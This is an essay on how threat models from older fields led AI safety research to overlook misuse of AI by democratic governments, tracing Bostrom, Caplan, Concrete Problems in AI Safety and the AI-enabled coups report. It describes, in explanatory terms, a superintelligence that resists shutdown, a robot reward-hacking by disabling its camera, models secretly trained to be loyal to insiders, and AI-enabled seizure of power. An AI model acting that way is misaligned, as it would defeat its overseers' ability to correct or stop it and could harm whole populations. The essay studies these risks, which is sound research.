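# How earlier technology debates shaped what AI safety counts as a risk

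## Threat models, and how to tell that one was inherited

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. It took shape in the mid-2010s, and laboratories, universities, charities and government institutes now employ people to work on it. Some of those people came from older fields: computer security, privacy engineering, online content moderation and the study of human extinction. Each of those fields already had a view of who causes harm, who suffers it, and whom to rely on to prevent it.

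AI safety researchers have written at length about terrorists, hackers and runaway machines. They appear to give less attention to a democratic government misusing AI against its own people. Documents can help establish how much less, and whether habits from the older fields explain the difference.

### What "AI safety" and "AI ethics" mean

The meaning of "AI safety" has changed more than once. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute writes that researchers worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015. The author thinks they did so partly to make their concern respectable by widening it to matters such as self-driving car crashes. Some of them later promoted "AI existential safety" to get the narrower meaning back. Today "AI safety" is often shorthand for extinction risk again, though it also covers a larger set of concerns.

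Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the field often treats bias, privacy breaches, distortions of the democratic process and private concentrations of power as marginal, even though many researchers would agree that AI safety includes any work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Where the field draws this boundary affects what researchers read, whom they work with, and which of them governments consult as experts.

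Lawmakers also disagree about what "safety" means. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination as a safety matter, with SB 1047, a California bill that concentrated on mass casualties and very large financial damage. Because the two documents focus on different harms, a model could satisfy either one and fail the other.

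AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability and the present social harms of AI. According to Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) in *Studying People to Study AI*, it gathered momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harms, and it puts the people those systems affect at its center. Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, draws the line roughly between the incremental effects of present AI and the transformative effects of future AI, while granting that the two overlap. An institutional definition works best for tracing who learned what from whom. By that definition, "AI safety" means the work that laboratories, institutes and related researchers do under that name, and "AI ethics" means work published mainly at two conferences, FAccT and AIES.

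### The four parts of a threat model

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a manual for the engineers who write internet standards, uses it to mean a description of the information, computing power and control of the system that an attacker can use against a resource. According to the manual, engineers use a threat model both to identify the threats that concern them and to "rule some threats explicitly out of scope". They exclude threats deliberately, because an attacker with enough determination and money can break nearly any system, and a designer who tried to address every threat would never finish.

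Outside engineering, a threat model has four parts: an adversary who might do harm, a victim, the means, and a trusted party who is supposed to prevent the harm or at least not cause it. The internet model of 2003 has all four. Its adversary has almost complete control of the channel between two computers and can read, alter or forge anything sent over it. The victims are the people communicating. The trusted parties are the computers at each end, and Rescorla and Korver assumed that nobody had compromised them. Someone who logs in to a bank from a café is therefore protected against a stranger on the café's network, but not against the bank selling their records.

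The trusted party is the easiest of the four parts to miss, because writers often leave it unstated. Rescorla and Korver were more open than most, writing that machines should serve authorised users "for the purposes that the owners intend". This doesn't account for an owner whose purposes are themselves the danger.

Security professionals know that a threat model can be too narrow. The Threat Modeling Manifesto reduces threat modeling to four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do well enough? It also warns against focusing too much on adversaries, assets or techniques. None of the four questions specifies an adversary, so practitioners supply one, usually from experience.

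### Framing and the choice of dangers

A threat model is a special case of what communication scholars call framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines this as selecting parts of "a perceived reality" and making them prominent to steer the audience towards a particular definition of the problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy. In his example, American reporters during the cold war identified certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors, and commended American support for the other side.

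Framing can change decisions while the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters said that one programme would certainly save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 percent chose it when they said that 400 people would die.

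What a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes, and omissions can sustain themselves. Entman observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites argued over whether to fight at once or try sanctions first. Hardly any proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not regard it as news, few members of the public took it up, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. A threat missing from a field's standard list could stay missing in the same way.

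*Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, argues that people have to select which dangers to worry about because no one can attend to them all. It explains their choices by social organisation. A review that year in The New York Review of Books retells the book's example of a people in Zaire who lived with fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for special concern. In the book's account, voluntary protest groups tend to fall apart, and believing that their pure membership faces a polluted world helps hold them together, so they keep that danger in view.

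According to a 2024 essay also titled *Risk and Culture*, deep green environmentalists saw the theory as part of a conspiracy by the chemical and nuclear industries. The 1982 reviewer made the better objection that some pollution is real. Industrial waste does make people ill, whereas vegetables in a herdsman's stomach do not make his cows ill, even if his people believe they do. Likewise, a fear about AI may be correct even if it can be traced to a community's habits, and a danger is not serious merely because a community ignores it.

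### Four source communities

Existential-risk research studies events that could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes the field's defining AI scenario as an arbitrarily capable agent beyond its designers' control. In this scenario, a machine is the adversary of everyone, including people not yet born. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces this line of thought from the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out a technical agenda of five problems.

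Cybersecurity defends computer systems against people who want to break into them, disable them or steal from them. Its practitioners picture an intelligent opponent who looks for the weakest point. They normally work for whoever owns the system.

Privacy engineers design systems that limit what others can learn about a person. *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (2025) says their traditional threat models concentrate on secrecy, or whether sensitive information has leaked. Real threats also include using data beyond the permitted purpose, sharing it improperly, and keeping it longer than agreed. An organisation can therefore pass a test of secrecy while misusing the data it holds.

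Content moderators, whose work companies often call trust and safety, enforce rules on what users may post or generate. They watch for users who post threats, fraud or abuse, on behalf of other users and the public. The company writes the rules and judges the cases.

| Community | Typically fears | Typically protects | Typically trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk research | An AI system beyond its designers' control | Humanity, including future generations | Careful developers |
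| Cybersecurity | Intruders, from lone criminals to hostile states | The owner and authorised users of a system | The owner, and the computers at each end |
| Privacy engineering | Anyone who learns what should stay secret | The people whom the data describe | The holder of the data, within its stated purpose |
| Content moderation | Abusive users | Other users and the public | The platform that writes the rules |

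The table is a hypothesis, and there is already evidence against parts of it. Internet engineers reached a consensus in 2014 that mass surveillance is an attack, whoever conducts it. Farrell and Tschofenig reasoned in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (2014) that states, companies and criminals use the same techniques, so a protocol cannot keep out the worst of them while letting in the benevolent. The survey *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015) includes the servers that provide a service among possible adversaries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention a 2023 catalogue of catastrophic AI risks that lists state surveillance alongside bioterrorism.

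Exceptions do not always replace the usual assumption, however. Seven years after the consensus on surveillance, *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (Arkko and Farrell, 2021) was still arguing that engineers should guard against endpoints whose interests differ from those of users. For each row, we therefore have to check whether AI safety inherited the usual assumption or the exception.

### A police force and a language model

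Suppose a police force in a democracy buys access to a commercial language model. Each morning an analyst gathers public posts about planned protests against a pension reform. The model summarises who is organising the protests, where people will meet, and which groups have fallen out with each other. The summaries go into a file that officers can search by name. No law forbids any of this. Four specialists review the system before it goes live.

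The content moderator reads a sample of requests and outputs, looking for threats, slurs, incitement and harassment. The summaries are sober and accurate, so the moderator has nothing to flag unless the vendor's terms bar the use outright.

The security engineer asks who might break in. Officers log in with two-factor authentication, and the connection to the vendor is encrypted. The engineer also tests whether a post with hidden instructions could hijack the model and corrupt a summary, and finds that the filters prevent this. The engineer does consider the protester in this check, as a possible attacker.

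The privacy engineer confirms that the posts were public, that only officers with the right role can open the file, that the vendor does not train on it, and that entries expire after ninety days. The engineer also finds no problem when checking the wider list of threats in *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment*. The police's use of the data matches its stated purpose, "public order planning", because they wrote that purpose themselves. A privacy lawyer might ask whether the collection is necessary at all, but the engineer can complete every item without asking that question.

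The existential-risk researcher looks for deception, resistance to correction, attempts to act outside the task, and dangerous knowledge of biology. The model writes summaries, a person reads them, and anyone on the team can switch it off.

All four sign, and each has done the job competently. But none has asked whether the police should keep a searchable record of people who organise lawful protests, whether some of those people will now stay at home, or what a later government might do with the record. In every review, the police had a trusted role as customer, system owner, data holder or operator.

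A reasonable reply is that engineers are not supposed to settle such questions, because a legislature authorises policing, judges review it, and voters can remove the people in charge. Four narrow checks are not a failure if those institutions do examine the system, but if they assume that the specialists have covered these questions, nobody will have examined them.

### Four tests of inheritance

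Two groups can reach the same assumption independently, so a resemblance between AI safety and an older field does not show that either borrowed from the other. Four kinds of evidence, which differ in strength, can help determine whether one did.

A threat model may have been inherited through people who moved from one field to another. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community that grew from the early 2000s around existential risk, longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) and effective altruism (a movement devoted to doing the most good). Its members now work across technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Career records are fairly easy to check, but they show only that fields were in contact. They don't show that beliefs carried over, because people can change their minds when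 they change jobs.

AI safety may have taken a method or a vocabulary from an earlier technology debate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that evaluators who test an AI model's resistance to attack specify a "threat model", which sets out the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In red-teaming, a common form of such testing, the tester plays an ill-intentioned user. Borrowed methods are better evidence of inheritance than borrowed staff, because a method can carry over its roles, here the user as attacker and the developer as defender, without anyone justifying them.

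Citations of older work are easy to count but hard to interpret as evidence of inheritance, because authors also cite work they reject. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead, partly because citations are a noisy signal of intellectual influence. A missing citation is also hard to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that separated subfields can "rediscover" each other's concepts without acknowledgement. To an outside reader, such a rediscovery looks much like unacknowledged borrowing.

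Finally, the gap must have existed in the older field first. This is the hardest test for the thesis to pass. If security engineers already treated democratic states as trusted before AI safety took shape, AI safety could have inherited that assumption. But in 2014 internet engineers counted state surveillance as an attack. If AI safety later overlooked it, the omission could not have come from them. Someone would have had to drop the threat in between, and that would need a different explanation.

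A convincing case for inheritance needs evidence that the earlier field had the same gap, and at least one route by which the gap could have reached AI safety. This still isn't proof, because a common cause, such as the same government funding both fields, would produce the same evidence.

### Rival explanations

Money is the most obvious alternative explanation. There is a precedent in risk analysis, the profession that grew up around the environmental disputes of the 1970s. Chauncey Starr, who wrote its founding paper in 1969, was vice chairman of an institute financed by electric utilities, as the New York Review of Books noted. Purchasing can also narrow a threat model. *A Public Comment on NCCoE's White Paper on Privacy-Enhancing Identity Brokers* (2016), a response to a US government cybersecurity centre, raised the concern that restricting designers to products on the market could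 lead them to consider only the adversaries those products can handle. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their trust-and-safety teams. If customers and funders explain the gap, organisations that take no government money should name state misuse more often than those that do, and a company's list of risks should change around the time it signs a government contract.

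If an organization left out a risk because of its legal remit, the evidence would be different. Farrell and Tschofenig called mass surveillance an attack, but the same document put the legal and political side of the problem outside the scope of their standards body, which can revise protocols but not laws. A government's AI institute may be in a similar position. Evidence of this would be an exclusion that copies the wording of a statute or mandate, or staff who take up the subject as soon as they move to a body with wider powers.

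State misuse may also be missing from the lists because it is hard to measure. Bo and colleagues, who surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, argue that benchmarks and simulated users save time and money but weaken construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. An evaluator can count how often a model gives instructions for making a toxin, but nobody has a comparable score for a protest that never took place. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* gives a related reason for confining itself to technical means, saying that they cannot by themselves deal with mass surveillance or the empowerment of authoritarian governments. If this explanation is right, the lists should also omit diffuse harms by companies and private individuals, and state misuse should appear on them soon after someone builds a usable test.

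AI safety researchers may also have left the subject to AI ethics. *ARCHES* (2020), a research agenda on existential safety, states that it neglects many non-existential and social issues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call such an arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence" and warn that problems on the border between the fields can be neglected. That is a real possibility, since Roytburg and Miller found that over 80 percent of collaborations stay within one camp. Evidence for this explanation would be safety documents that leave the topic to AI ethics and ethics papers that address it. If AI ethics researchers seldom study intelligence agencies either, the division of labour left a gap in the research.

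The explanation most favourable to the field is that people in it considered the threat from democratic governments and judged that courts and elections already restrain it, but do little to restrain a determined terrorist or a machine beyond human control. Someone with limited time could reasonably start with the danger that has fewer checks on it. This explanation is also the hardest to distinguish from inheritance, because people in an older field may have made the judgement long ago and passed on only the conclusion. A written argument that names the threat, examines the safeguards and ranks the threat lower would be strong evidence of judgement. Revising the list as safeguards change would also be strong evidence. If people are relying on courts, they should add the threat to their lists when a government defies a ruling, and should worry more about democracies with weak courts. Silence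 is harder to interpret, because people leave out both what they think is too obvious to mention and what has never occurred to them.

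## Existential-risk research: from tyranny to misaligned machines, and back

When the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of an existential risk, his list of such risks included a "repressive totalitarian global regime". So if AI safety inherited its neglect of governments from existential-risk research, the older field must have started neglecting them later.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly, and reserved "existential" for those that are both global and permanent. He called lesser global disasters "endurable", but noted that this does not mean acceptable. One of his examples was a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. It would be horrible, and persecuted groups might not survive it, but humanity could eventually recover.

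This definition excludes most of the harm governments do to people. A police state in one country affects too few people to qualify, and a worldwide tyranny that collapses after fifty years does not last long enough. Bostrom could therefore leave ordinary state misuse off his list without taking a view on whether democracies deserve trust.

Two of Bostrom's scenarios involve oppressive government. In one, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement dominates the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. In the other, an intolerant world government permits only a small part of the good that a more advanced civilisation could achieve. Bostrom added that a small group could form such a government by controlling the first superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, and choosing its goals. The possible tyrants here are the machine's "owners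 or designers", whom later safety research often treated as the trusted party.

Nick Bostrom roughly ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct by how likely he thought they were. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone turns it off, and fourth was a badly programmed superintelligence.

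### Caplan's case against world government

The fullest early treatment of tyranny was the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long, and Caplan asked whether that was inherent or, as he put it in his summary *What the Future Holds*, "a lucky accident".

He thought luck had a lot to do with it. The Soviet Union and Maoist China were most secure when they were starving millions of people, so failure did not bring them down. They softened because Stalin and Mao died and their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. The successors had also seen that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could close its borders to prevent such comparisons, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might lose a war to them.

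A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because its citizens would have no freer country to envy and it would have no rival to fall behind. Caplan doubted that better surveillance of the public would make much difference, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year had been enough to keep a nation afraid. He thought the main danger to such regimes came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. Brain scans or genetic tests might expose these sceptics before a succession, and life extension might make a succession unnecessary.

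Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present system of separate states does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically but might later turn totalitarian, with no free country left outside it. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom had also suggested that a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might let one nation subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible because modern communications would stop the first nation from keeping its monopoly on the technology long enough.

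He put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years, and then last a thousand more, at 5 percent, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. If genetic screening for personality became cheap and accurate, his estimate was 3 percent with parents free to decide and 10 percent under extensive government regulation. The number of countries affected his estimate far more, from 0.1 percent if that number did not fall over the thousand years to 25 percent if it fell to one. These figures also imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20 percent chance, since a quarter of anything larger would exceed his overall estimate of 5 percent.

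Caplan also applied the argument to his fellow contributors. He wrote that totalitarianism becomes more likely when movements see a grave danger and demand great sacrifices, so "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for world government. For new technologies, he recommended freedom for individuals and "heavy scrutiny for government".

In a 2008 post on the blog Econlib, he wrote that the book had not scared him, that only nuclear war gave him pause, and that anyone who feared for their future after reading his own chapter was taking him too seriously.

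By 2008, existential-risk researchers had a written argument that an elected government could become a global catastrophe. But the argument concerned world government over a thousand years, and it barely addressed what a present-day democracy might do with a new technology.

### How the machine became the adversary

A different line of thought was developing at the same time. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace it to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe and benevolent superintelligence. The institute later shifted its focus from building such a machine to the dangers it would pose.

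Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as an answer to whose values the machine should follow. It should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. Burden et al. note that he left open how much agreement would be enough. That is normally a political question, since a government and the people it watches may well want different things.

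Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the arguments for treating the machine itself as the adversary. In the best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and resists being switched off because that would mean fewer paperclips. Two general claims support this story, in which no one has to be malicious. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very clever machine can have a worthless aim. The second is that almost any aim gives a machine reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.

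The presumed victim also changed. Wang observes that people worried about existential safety answer "safety for whom?" with all of humanity, without distinguishing between groups. If everyone dies, it hardly matters who was rich or poor, in office or under surveillance. But those distinctions are essential to describing state misuse, because the government usually benefits from it.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided the problem of control in two. A project's sponsor must first make sure that the developers act in the sponsor's interest, and the project must then make sure that the machine does what the project wants. He concentrated on the second problem because he considered it new, whereas employers and governments already have ways of managing the people who work for them. This was a reasoned choice, which suggests that he had not simply overlooked human wrongdoing. But he defined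 the first problem as disloyalty to the sponsor, which left out sponsors with bad intentions.

The standard vocabulary also leaves open whose values an AI system serves. Burden et al. call a system aligned if its behaviour matches the values of a person, an organisation or all of humanity. By that definition, a model that faithfully helps a president cancel an election is aligned with the president.

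*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues wrote at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, turned these worries into ordinary engineering. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Most of their examples concerned a cleaning robot, which makes the five problems that Roytburg and Miller list easy to picture:

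| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone because it cannot ask its owner about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

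In all five cases the owner wants a clean room and the robot gets it wrong. Amodei and his colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but that their paper was about something else. They listed the abuse of machine learning to harm people among the related questions they left to others. Their agenda covered only accidents, which later writers would treat as a separate category from misuse and structural risk.

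They had a good practical reason for this, since much of the public discussion concerned extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and they thought researchers could study accidents productively without invoking those scenarios. This approach evidently suited the technical literature. As late as 2020, *ARCHES* reported that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length.

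Bostrom and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) both gave reasons for setting human misconduct aside, so these texts are better evidence of deliberate choice than of inherited habit. Inheritance is more plausible among students who later learned the field from the paper's five problems. They would have picked up a threat model in which the operator means well, and might never have read the reasons for it.

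### Surveillance as a remedy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom returned to the powerful state, this time as a possible safeguard. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mainly through luck.

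His central example is "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb needs material that is very hard to produce, but physicists did not know that in advance. He imagines that anyone could have made a bomb at home by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Millions of people would then have been able to destroy a city, and a few of them would have wanted to.

The argument then goes as follows:

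1. The world is in what Bostrom calls a "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate. And human motives vary so much that some people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
2. If technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves this condition. By devastation he means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.
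3. There are four ways to reduce the danger: restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals well enough to stop them in advance, or govern the world well enough to stop states.
4. The first two cannot be relied on in general. One inventor can defeat a ban, and a change of heart would have to reach almost everybody. A general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would therefore require very effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

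Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways a government could use the system.

Suppose that software watches eight billion people and wrongly flags one in ten thousand of them each day. Officers would then look into the lives of 800,000 innocent people a day, and nearly everyone they watched would be innocent.

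Bostrom concedes that surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on every part of life. Global governance could also remove useful competition between states. He warns that building a system capable of "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way, and suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its operation. He presents the vulnerable world as a hypothesis, and says that a reason in favour of such measures need not outweigh the reasons against them.

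The paper identifies the threat from governments and considers safeguards against it, which is strong evidence of judgement. It also reverses the roles in Caplan's chapter. For Caplan, the danger was a government with no rivals, and individuals could mostly be left alone. In the easy-nukes case, the danger is an unknown individual, and the remedy depends on a government that can watch everyone. States are adversaries elsewhere in the paper, for example when each is tempted to strike first with a new weapon, but the remedy there is an even higher authority.

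Caplan had in effect replied eleven years earlier, when he warned that unification might be a greater threat than the dangers used to justify it. He and Bostrom disagree about how the chance of drawing a black ball compares with the chance that a world government goes bad, which nobody has measured. Caplan's advice could be fatal if black balls are common, but if they are rare, Bostrom's remedy could create the permanent tyranny that he himself listed as an existential risk in 2002.

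Other critics asked who should make that comparison. *Democratising Risk* calls on scholars of existential risk to state their moral and empirical assumptions, diversify their approaches and make the field's judgement more democratic. This matters to the case for surveillance because the people who would wear the tags might weigh the risks differently from the philosophers who imagined the tags. But giving up dangerous technology would also have victims. A reader of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reply to Bostrom, pointed out that the pre-industrial world held only about 800 million people, so someone would have to decide which tenth of humanity would survive a return to it.

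### The community that carried these ideas

Texts influence a field only if people read and act on them. Ahmed and colleagues begin their study of AI safety with an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes part in online forums and decides on a career reducing AI risk. The student then joins a technology company and builds language models, while reading safety papers that members of the same community post on its forums.

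To find out how such a community sustains itself, they examined four sites: online community-building, including web forums and career advice; AI forecasting; AI safety research; and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the method as ethnography, the close observation of a group's practices. Yudkowsky created one of the forums, LessWrong, which, according to *From paperclips to bombs*, has been a primary hub for debate about AI risk for over a decade.

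Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its activities reinforce each other. For instance, forums recruit people, and prizes reward work on the questions the forums discuss. In a passage that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, Ahmed and colleagues describe practitioners as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events" caused by deploying machine learning.

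Funding helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt the same year, but the community survived.

Shazeda Ahmed came to the subject from research on state power. Her biography at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, says she did fieldwork in Beijing on how technology companies and the Chinese government collaborated on the country's social credit system. Someone with that experience might notice more quickly than a machine-learning engineer when a discussion of AI risk leaves out the state.

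The study documents a route by which a threat model could spread, but Ahmed and colleagues chose places where the community gathers, which makes agreement easier to see than dissent. They also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so the study cannot establish that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or any other young field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* objects that Ahmed and colleagues warned of intellectual monoculture without proposing standards for better research. The objection is fair, though they had set out only to describe the community.

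Critics inside and outside the community worry that it is insular. Bo and colleagues report that other scholars blamed the field's ties to effective altruism and longtermism for making it ideologically uniform and closed to outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers left behind the problems of academia and perhaps some of its strengths too. The community's political influence is also disputed. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw signs of influence in a US Senate roadmap with a section on guarding against AI risks, but considered the effect uncertain.

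The field has also changed since the study. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes in Britain, Canada and elsewhere entered a field that had depended largely on one donor. Philanthropists' ideas therefore explain the years before 2023 better than the years since. After 2023, government funding gave researchers a new possible reason to say little about governments.

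### What seventeen experts believed

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts the same set of questions between March 2023 and February 2024, including whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how. If the community had been a monoculture, its members should have given similar accounts of how AI could go wrong.

The most common answer was the one from *Superintelligence*, in which a misaligned AI takes over. Of the 17 people interviewed, seven accepted this story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so the other eight were not necessarily undecided. The sample was also unrepresentative, because it included only people who took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from Yudkowsky's institute, where this traditional view was probably strongest.

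Even so, the answers varied more than the interviewer had expected. Nora Belrose gave an AI takeover about a 1 percent chance and a permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power about 5 percent. If a machine took over, she thought it would be a military system, since it would already have weapons. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that do not follow social and legal rules could destroy trust in banks, courts and other institutions, much as a bank run does. Alex Turner thought language models were already good at understanding what people mean, and that if an AI took over, it would be because a human had asked it to.

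Turner's example of such a human was North Korea. When respondents discussed governments closer to home, they usually described them as protectors. Seven emphasised regulation as a way to prevent disaster, although two others were unenthusiastic about it. Ajeya Cotra hoped that developers would warn the government when tests showed a dangerous trend. Holly Elmore favoured emergency powers that would let governments order companies to isolate a rogue model and shut down its data centres.

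These proposals make sense if the emergency is a rogue machine. But the same powers would let a government switch off a model that its opponents rely on, and the published discussion of the idea does not cover who would decide that an emergency exists. The experts disagreed considerably about the adversary and much less about the trusted party. We would expect this pattern if AI safety inherited its view of risk from earlier debates, though seventeen conversations are limited evidence.

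### The return of human power-seekers

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a few people, or even one, seize control of a state. All three belonged to the AI safety field. Davidson had worked at Open Philanthropy, one of its major funders, and at the UK's AI Security Institute.

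The report starts from the premise that seizing power has always taken many people. A general needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd, and a president who ignores the courts needs officials who will carry out the orders. Any of them may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. AI that can do their work removes this check, and the report identifies three ways this could happen.

The simplest way is open loyalty. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems built to obey only that leader. Loyalty could also be secret. Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that model helps build later ones, they could acquire the same loyalty. The third way is exclusive access. If AI research becomes automated, one company or government could pull far ahead and have the equivalent of millions of expert planners, hackers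 and weapons designers that nobody else can use.

Bostrom and Caplan disagreed over whether one nation could use a breakthrough to subjugate the rest, and exclusive access reopens that question. Caplan argued that no one could keep a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. The argument in the coups report does not require a monopoly lasting years, because automated research might make a lead of months decisive. Much of the report's case depends on whether it would, which is still an open question.

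Wiblin (2025) summarises his interview with Davidson in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describing three forms that the seizure of power could take. In a military coup, the plotters subvert existing armed forces. With "self-built hard power", a private group creates its own AI-controlled forces. In "autocratisation", elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

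The last of these locates the threat within democracies. The report acknowledges that coups are rare in established democracies, but attributes much of that safety to the number of people who would have to cooperate. If AI replaces those people, a long record of stability is weaker evidence about the future. This departs from the assumption that courts and elections are already enough to contain the problem. Courts depend on officials to enforce their rulings, and the report describes how AI could make those officials unnecessary.

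The proposed safeguards follow from the three mechanisms and count senior figures in the company and the state among the possible adversaries. AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and no one person should control all military systems. Developers should let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and should protect the models against tampering by the developers' own staff. They should also share information about what their models can do, and give several independent bodies access to the most powerful capabilities. Governments should buy AI systems from more than one developer.

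These rules would be hard to adopt because legislatures, companies and military commands would have to act before a crisis, and some of the people deciding are the ones the rules are meant to restrain. The paper's answer is that few people know in advance whether they would be the one to seize power, so most leaders have an interest in making sure nobody can.

The field took up the subject quickly. In 2025 AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI, released a long interview titled *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, had been one of the 17 experts. By early 2026 the idea had also reached company policy. Under Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, the models were to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

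In a discussion of how human and machine takeovers are related, a commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* noted that if an AI conquered a country and handed it to the person who had asked it to, alignment would seem to be working. The commenter also thought that anyone attempting such a coup would make a machine takeover easier, because they would have to trust the AI with force and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If so, even researchers who care only about misaligned machines have reason to worry about coups by presidents and generals.

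In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar warned that power could also become concentrated gradually, without a coup, as economic inequality grows and AI erodes people's ability to understand what is happening.

### Which kind of tyranny was missing

The threat of oppressive government never disappeared from existential-risk research. The effective altruism movement, which directed people into work on misaligned machines, also addressed tyranny. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, cites Caplan's chapter, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) and a research agenda on AI governance by Allan Dafoe.

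Existential-risk research continued to count a particular kind of tyranny as a risk. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the movement's online forum, describes totalitarianism as the complete, enforced subservience of a whole population, and calls it stable if the regime lasts for centuries or millennia. This applies Bostrom's 2002 test of permanence to governments. It directs attention to the worst possible regime and away from lesser abuses that are already feasible.

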